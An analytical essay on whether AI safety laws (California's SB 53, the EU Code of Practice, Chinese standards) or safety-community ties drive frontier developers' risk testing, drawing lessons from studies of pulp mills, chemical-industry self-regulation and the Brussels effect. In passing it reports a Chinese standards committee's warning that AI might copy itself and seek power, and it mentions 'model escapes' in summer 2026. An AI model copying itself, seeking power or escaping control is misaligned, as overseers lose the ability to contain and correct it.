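The bill's sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Supporters in September included many safety groups, such as Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Life Institute, as well as labour unions, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and other business groups opposed the bill. The California Chamber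 of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. They argued that it should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, citing DeepSeek as a smaller firm with an influential model.

Several supporters of the law also provide the evidence on whether it works. The Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch publish ratings of developers, and The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The same community therefore advocates for the law, measures developers' testing and does some of the informal enforcement, though this doesn't make its findings wrong.

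Anthropic wrote to the committee that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Senator Scott Wiener's office likewise described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments. If so, we should expect little new testing from firms already keeping those commitments. Anthropic also argued that, without the law, competition might lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If the law prevents such cuts, before-and-after comparisons would miss that effect because they would show no change.

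### Influence on Chinese rules

Chinese documents show a weaker form of the same pattern. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft the national standard, but its list of risks leaves out weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so there is no sign that the safety community influenced it.

The community has a more plausible route into non-binding guidance. Concordia AI wrote its July 2025 framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director, Zhou Bowen, now chairs the standards committee's working group on AI safety, so ideas from the framework could reach official standards through him. However, the committee had already warned in September 2024 that AI might copy itself and seek power. No published drafting record comparable to the European or Californian ones shows where that warning came from, and the committee has not turned it into a required test.

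### Law as a route for community influence

A small example shows how this affects attempts to separate law from ties. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that one unit of community effort raises testing directly by 0.3 units, for instance by supplying trained staff and free tools. It also makes the law stricter by 0.5 units, and each unit of strictness raises testing by 0.6. Writing C for community effort, L for legal strictness and T for testing, and leaving out everything else:

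L = 0.5 × C

T = 0.3 × C + 0.6 × L

An extra unit of community effort adds 0.3 directly and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 through the law, for a total of 0.6. A researcher who compares places with equally strict laws will find only the direct effect. If the researcher treats that as the community's whole effect and attributes the rest to the law, they will underestimate the community's effect by half.

Comparing the ratings of the five American firms can't show what the safety community achieved by changing the rules, because all five face the same ones. SB 53, for example, applies to both xAI and Anthropic. If safety groups helped to pass it and it made both firms test more, the community would have had a large effect without widening the gap between firms with strong and weak ties to it. The gap might even have narrowed, since firms that tested little had more to add.

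Holding the law constant can also distort the direct effect. Suppose that a public scare makes the law stricter by one unit per unit of alarm, and also raises testing directly by 0.4, because customers start asking questions. One place has one unit of community effort and no scare. Another has no community effort and half a unit of alarm. Both have a strictness of 0.5:

| | From community effort | From the law | From the scare | Total testing |
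|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second place | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The researcher finds a difference of 0.1, which underestimates even the direct effect of 0.3. A place with a strict law but no safety community must have had some other reason to pass the law, and that reason may also affect testing. The model escapes of summer 2026 could be one such reason, since they alarmed regulators and also gave developers their own reasons for caution.

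### Governments' own reasons to legislate

Lawmakers also had reasons to act that did not come from the safety community. Corporate Europe Observatory traces the political interest in general-purpose AI to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which would have put pressure on lawmakers even without safety groups. The third draft of the Code cites the EU's usual aims of a functioning internal market, a level playing field and protection of fundamental rights. When he signed SB 53, the Governor of California (2025) pointed to the federal government's failure to pass comprehensive AI policy and to California's position as a leader in AI.

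The votes in California also suggest that the bill had wider support than a few specialist groups could produce. The privacy committee passed it 10 to 0 in July. The Senate's earlier 37-to-0 vote is weaker evidence, because it came before Wiener added the transparency rules. Unions and children's groups had their own reasons to want rules for AI companies.

Safety advocates also lost many of their demands. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required testing, and the legislature removed the audits from its successor, SB 53. If advocates had controlled the process, SB 53 would look much more like SB 1047. Their influence is easier to document in the details, such as which dangers developers must consider and what a framework should contain, than in the decision to legislate.

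A law can also influence firms that the community failed to persuade. In the invented example, a firm with no community ties still tests 0.3 units more when the law becomes stricter by 0.5. The nearest real case is xAI, which took its list of main risks from the Code, though its framework changed more than its public tests did. China's filing system is stronger evidence that law alone can lead to testing, since it makes developers run thousands of content tests that safety groups never asked for.

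Who first proposed a rule may not matter to a legislator. If one more unit of strictness raises testing by 0.6, it does so whether a safety group, a company or a minister proposed the rule. The origin matters more to someone deciding whether to fund safety groups, because a grant that produces no visible change at any one developer may still help change the rules for all of them.

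## What studies of other regulated industries found

Pulp mills and chemical plants offer more cases and longer records than the dozen or so AI developers. They have faced strict laws, voluntary codes and pressure from activists for decades. Many must also measure and report their pollution, so researchers can check whether a rule or promise changed both what a plant did and what its owner said. Pollution is an imperfect stand-in for frontier risk testing, but the studies also examine how far law explains companies' behavior compared with other pressures.

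### Pulp mills under different laws

Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, compared 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the American states of Washington and Georgia. They interviewed managers at each mill, and often regulators and activists too, and collected pollution figures for 1998 and 1999. One of their main measures, obtained for 12 of the mills, was biological oxygen demand (BOD), a standard gauge of organic waste in water.

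American regulators punished mills more often than regulators in the other countries, who preferred to negotiate. American mills were still not the cleanest, which suggests that fear of penalties did not decide how clean a mill was. Differences between jurisdictions in biochemical oxygen demand (BOD), a measure of organic pollution in water, were not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted the mills by management style. "True believers" cut pollution partly on principle, and "environmental strategists" did so because they thought it paid in the long run. "Committed compliers" took the rules seriously but rarely tried to do more than the rules required, while "reluctant compliers" did the minimum. The table groups the same 12 mills both ways.

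| Group | Mills | Average BOD (kg per day) |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 4 | 1,711 |
| Washington | 4 | 2,960 |
| New Zealand | 2 | 3,259 |
| Georgia | 2 | 3,515 |
| True believers | 3 | 1,288 |
| Environmental strategists | 4 | 2,304 |
| Committed compliers | 4 | 3,607 |
| Reluctant compliers | 1 | 4,726 |

The calculation used for the AI ratings gives similar results here. Jurisdiction accounts for 26% of the variation in BOD, and management style accounts for 58%. Random groups of the same sizes as the jurisdictions would account for 27% on average, so jurisdiction explains no more than chance would.

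The figure for management style probably overstates the effect of attitudes, because the researchers judged style partly by what managers had done, such as training staff and auditing their own mills. Those actions overlap with the performance that style is supposed to explain. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing their measures of style before they analysed the pollution data. Money also played a part, because mills whose parent companies had higher profit margins in the early 1990s tended to have greener managers later. Among AI developers, capability and community ties are similarly hard to separate.

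Local pressure helps explain some differences that law can't. Two of the study's mills, TS and JF, were in Washington and answered to the same agencies. TS was in a city, in view of downtown offices, and its environmental manager met most of the local activist groups two or three times a month. JF was the main employer in a small, remote town. TS discharged 1,271 kg of BOD a day and JF an estimated 4,726 kg, although JF's owner was the larger company.

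Kagan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that regulation was the main cause of the industry's long-run improvement. British Columbia's 22 mills cut their BOD per ton of pulp by 91% between 1990 and 1999. The biggest cuts came from expensive equipment, which mills often installed in response to pending or expected rules. Rules also assured cleaner firms that their competitors would have to spend the same money. Managers and neighbours explained much of the remaining difference between mills.

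The same could be true of AI developers. If European law had raised the rating of all nine firms in the AI Safety Index by one point, the gaps between them would not have changed, and country would still account for 53% of the variation. A ranking of which firms test more than others therefore can't show how much they would all test without the law.

By contrast, the review *Environmental Regulation in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (2025) finds that self-regulation, certification and community pressure had relatively modest effects. It attributes large emission cuts to long-term targets, generous deadlines and trust between firms and regulators. These findings are compatible with the comparison of mills if community pressure matters more for the differences between mills than for the industry's overall progress. In *Environmental Performance of Canadian Pulp and Paper Plants*, managers ranked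 government and the public as their most important sources of pressure, ahead of investors and customers.

### Promises without penalties

Many AI developers have made safety pledges that carry no penalty for breaking them. The American chemical industry made similar commitments in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Its trade association required members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme with more than 100 management practices.

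The programme told firms which procedures to have but not how much pollution to cut. Members assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

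Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members. After the programme began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' rate by about 2, adjusted for size and other differences between firms.

The study found no sign that the programme had a benefit, but it does not establish that the programme made its members worse. The negative effect was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared firms with themselves over time, which removes any fixed differences between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately.

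Nuclear power had a more successful programme, which King and Lenox attribute partly to the government regulator behind it. The industry's own institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can judge a firm's performance and impose consequences. Responsible Care later moved in that direction. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's later account, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), says that effective programmes also rely on pressure from non-profits or the threat of regulation.

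Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when firms keep promises to regulate themselves, using a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Inspection therefore seems to help firms that already intend to comply more than it persuades others to do so, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement.

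Among the AI pledges, the Seoul commitments and the Chinese industry's 2024 commitments most resemble early Responsible Care. The White House accord does call for outside auditors, but it has no penalties either. The European Code of Practice is closer to the nuclear case because it requires independent evaluators in most cases and is backed by a regulator that can fine firms.

The study of facilities under the Clean Air Act suggests that close supervision by the AI Office would have the most effect on signatories that already intended to test, and less on those with a history of missed commitments. Dirtier firms joined Responsible Care, whereas most of the large developers that signed the Code already had safety frameworks, so comparing signatories with other firms would make the Code look more effective than it is.

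### Whether strict European rules spread

The studies above mostly treat a law's effects as ending at the border. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argues that strict EU rules often become global without a treaty. A firm that sells in Europe must follow European rules there, and if making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two, it will follow those rules everywhere. This is the de facto Brussels effect. The firm may then lobby its own government to impose the same rules on its domestic competitors. The adoption of similar laws outside the EU is the de jure Brussels effect.

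Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions for the effect:

- The market is large enough that firms don't want to leave it.
- The regulator has the expertise and power to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, as opposed to capital.
- Firms can't cheaply or practically keep different standards for different markets.

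In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied a version of this theory to the first draft of the AI Act. They tentatively forecast both kinds of effect for parts of the law, especially for "high-risk" products such as medical devices. The draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, but they noted that lawmakers might add some. They thought developers of such models might follow EU rules worldwide if complying meant fundamentally changing the model. Anderljung later helped draft the Code's safety chapter.

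Siegmann and Anderljung also expected China to be more likely than the United States to copy European rules, although they thought some spread to California was plausible. Of the two, only California has legislated on severe risks. Its law can't be credited to Europe alone, since its drafters also drew on what American companies already did. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that two places may pass similar laws because they face the same problem.

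#### Market size and enforcement

The market condition seems to hold for the leading American developers, which sell worldwide. To use invented figures, suppose one of them earns €500 million a year in profit from Europe and the required tests cost €3 million. The tests alone would not drive it out of Europe. A Chinese developer that gives away its weights and earns €2 million in Europe would lose money by staying and testing. The same law may therefore have much less influence on a firm with few European sales.

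The Act covers whoever supplies the model in Europe, so a developer can't avoid it by relocating its headquarters. European consumers can't avoid the rules by moving either. European law also requires more testing than California's. The theory is weakest on enforcement, because it assumes that a firm must either comply or leave. Where enforcement is lax, as it was before the Commission could impose fines, a firm can also stay and ignore the rule.

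#### The cost of separate versions

Training a second model just for Europe would be very expensive, so developers usually have reason to sell the same one everywhere. If a firm tests that model's ability to help with biological weapons for European regulators, the result applies in every market. On this reasoning, testing should spread more easily than most things the EU regulates.

Other duties are much easier to confine to Europe. A developer can send its report to the AI Office and publish nothing, or apply a stricter filter only to European users. It can also release a model in the United States first and finish the required tests before the European launch, too late to affect the first release. The Brussels effect may therefore lead firms to run more tests without making them public or giving them much influence over decisions.

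#### Withholding a product

Siegmann and Anderljung treat the choice to stay in the European market as the first step, because a firm that leaves has no reason to comply. AI developers can also keep particular models out of Europe while selling others there, as Meta has done, or delay a model's European launch for a few months. A developer loses less by doing either than by leaving, so these options weaken the effect even where the market as a whole is too valuable to abandon.

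If the effect applies to testing, European rules will also raise testing at American firms, and grouping firms by headquarters will understate the influence of law.

European influence can also spread without law. Among the pulp mills for which Kagan and colleagues had figures, one in Georgia discharged the least chlorinated compounds. Its owner had decided in 1989 to cut these discharges because European customers worried about dioxin, a toxic by-product of bleaching, in its diapers. An American AI developer might likewise test more because a European bank or ministry asks for the results. A researcher would have to rule out such requests as the cause before crediting the AI Act with the extra testing.

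### Where the comparison breaks down

The finding that law can improve a whole industry without removing the differences between firms should apply to AI, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to the pulp industry. The warning about promises that nobody checks should also apply. The size of the effects does not, because pollution researchers could measure something that AI researchers can't.

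Mills discharge waste every day, but the harms that frontier risk testing is meant to prevent may never have happened. Suppose each of twelve developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and better testing would halve it. The chance of no catastrophe in ten years would be about 30% without the better testing and 55% with it, so ten years without one would be weak evidence that the testing worked. King and Lenox faced a milder version of this problem. Accidents were too rare to reveal much about a firm's performance, so they studied routine emissions instead. The nearest AI equivalents are near misses and the tests themselves, but a firm that tests more will also find and report more problems.

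AI also changes too fast for these methods. In the pulp study, a parent company's finances in 1990–1994 predicted its mills' pollution in 1998–1999, but its finances in 1998–1999 did not, presumably because new equipment takes years to plan and build. If AI laws took as long to have an effect, developers would have replaced their models several times before anyone could measure it. The delay may be shorter for AI, since a company can commission a new test much faster than it can build a treatment plant.

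The small number of AI developers limits what researchers can learn, but it doesn't rule out useful studies. Kagan and colleagues acknowledged that fourteen mills were too few to estimate the separate effect of each cause. They still learned a good deal, because managers spoke to them in confidence and they could check what the managers said against measured discharges. No comparable study of AI developers has combined confidential interviews with full test records.

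Community pressure also works differently in AI than it did in the pulp industry. The activists who influenced pulp mills were mostly outsiders, and a mill's neighbours could see and smell what it did. The AI safety community includes founders and employees of the firms it wants to influence, and the public can't observe a missing test. Developers' ties to this community therefore resemble the management styles in the pulp study more than the local protests. Public criticism of a developer, such as the reaction to Grok 4's missing system card, is more like the pressure on the mill in the city, but it depends on someone noticing the omission.
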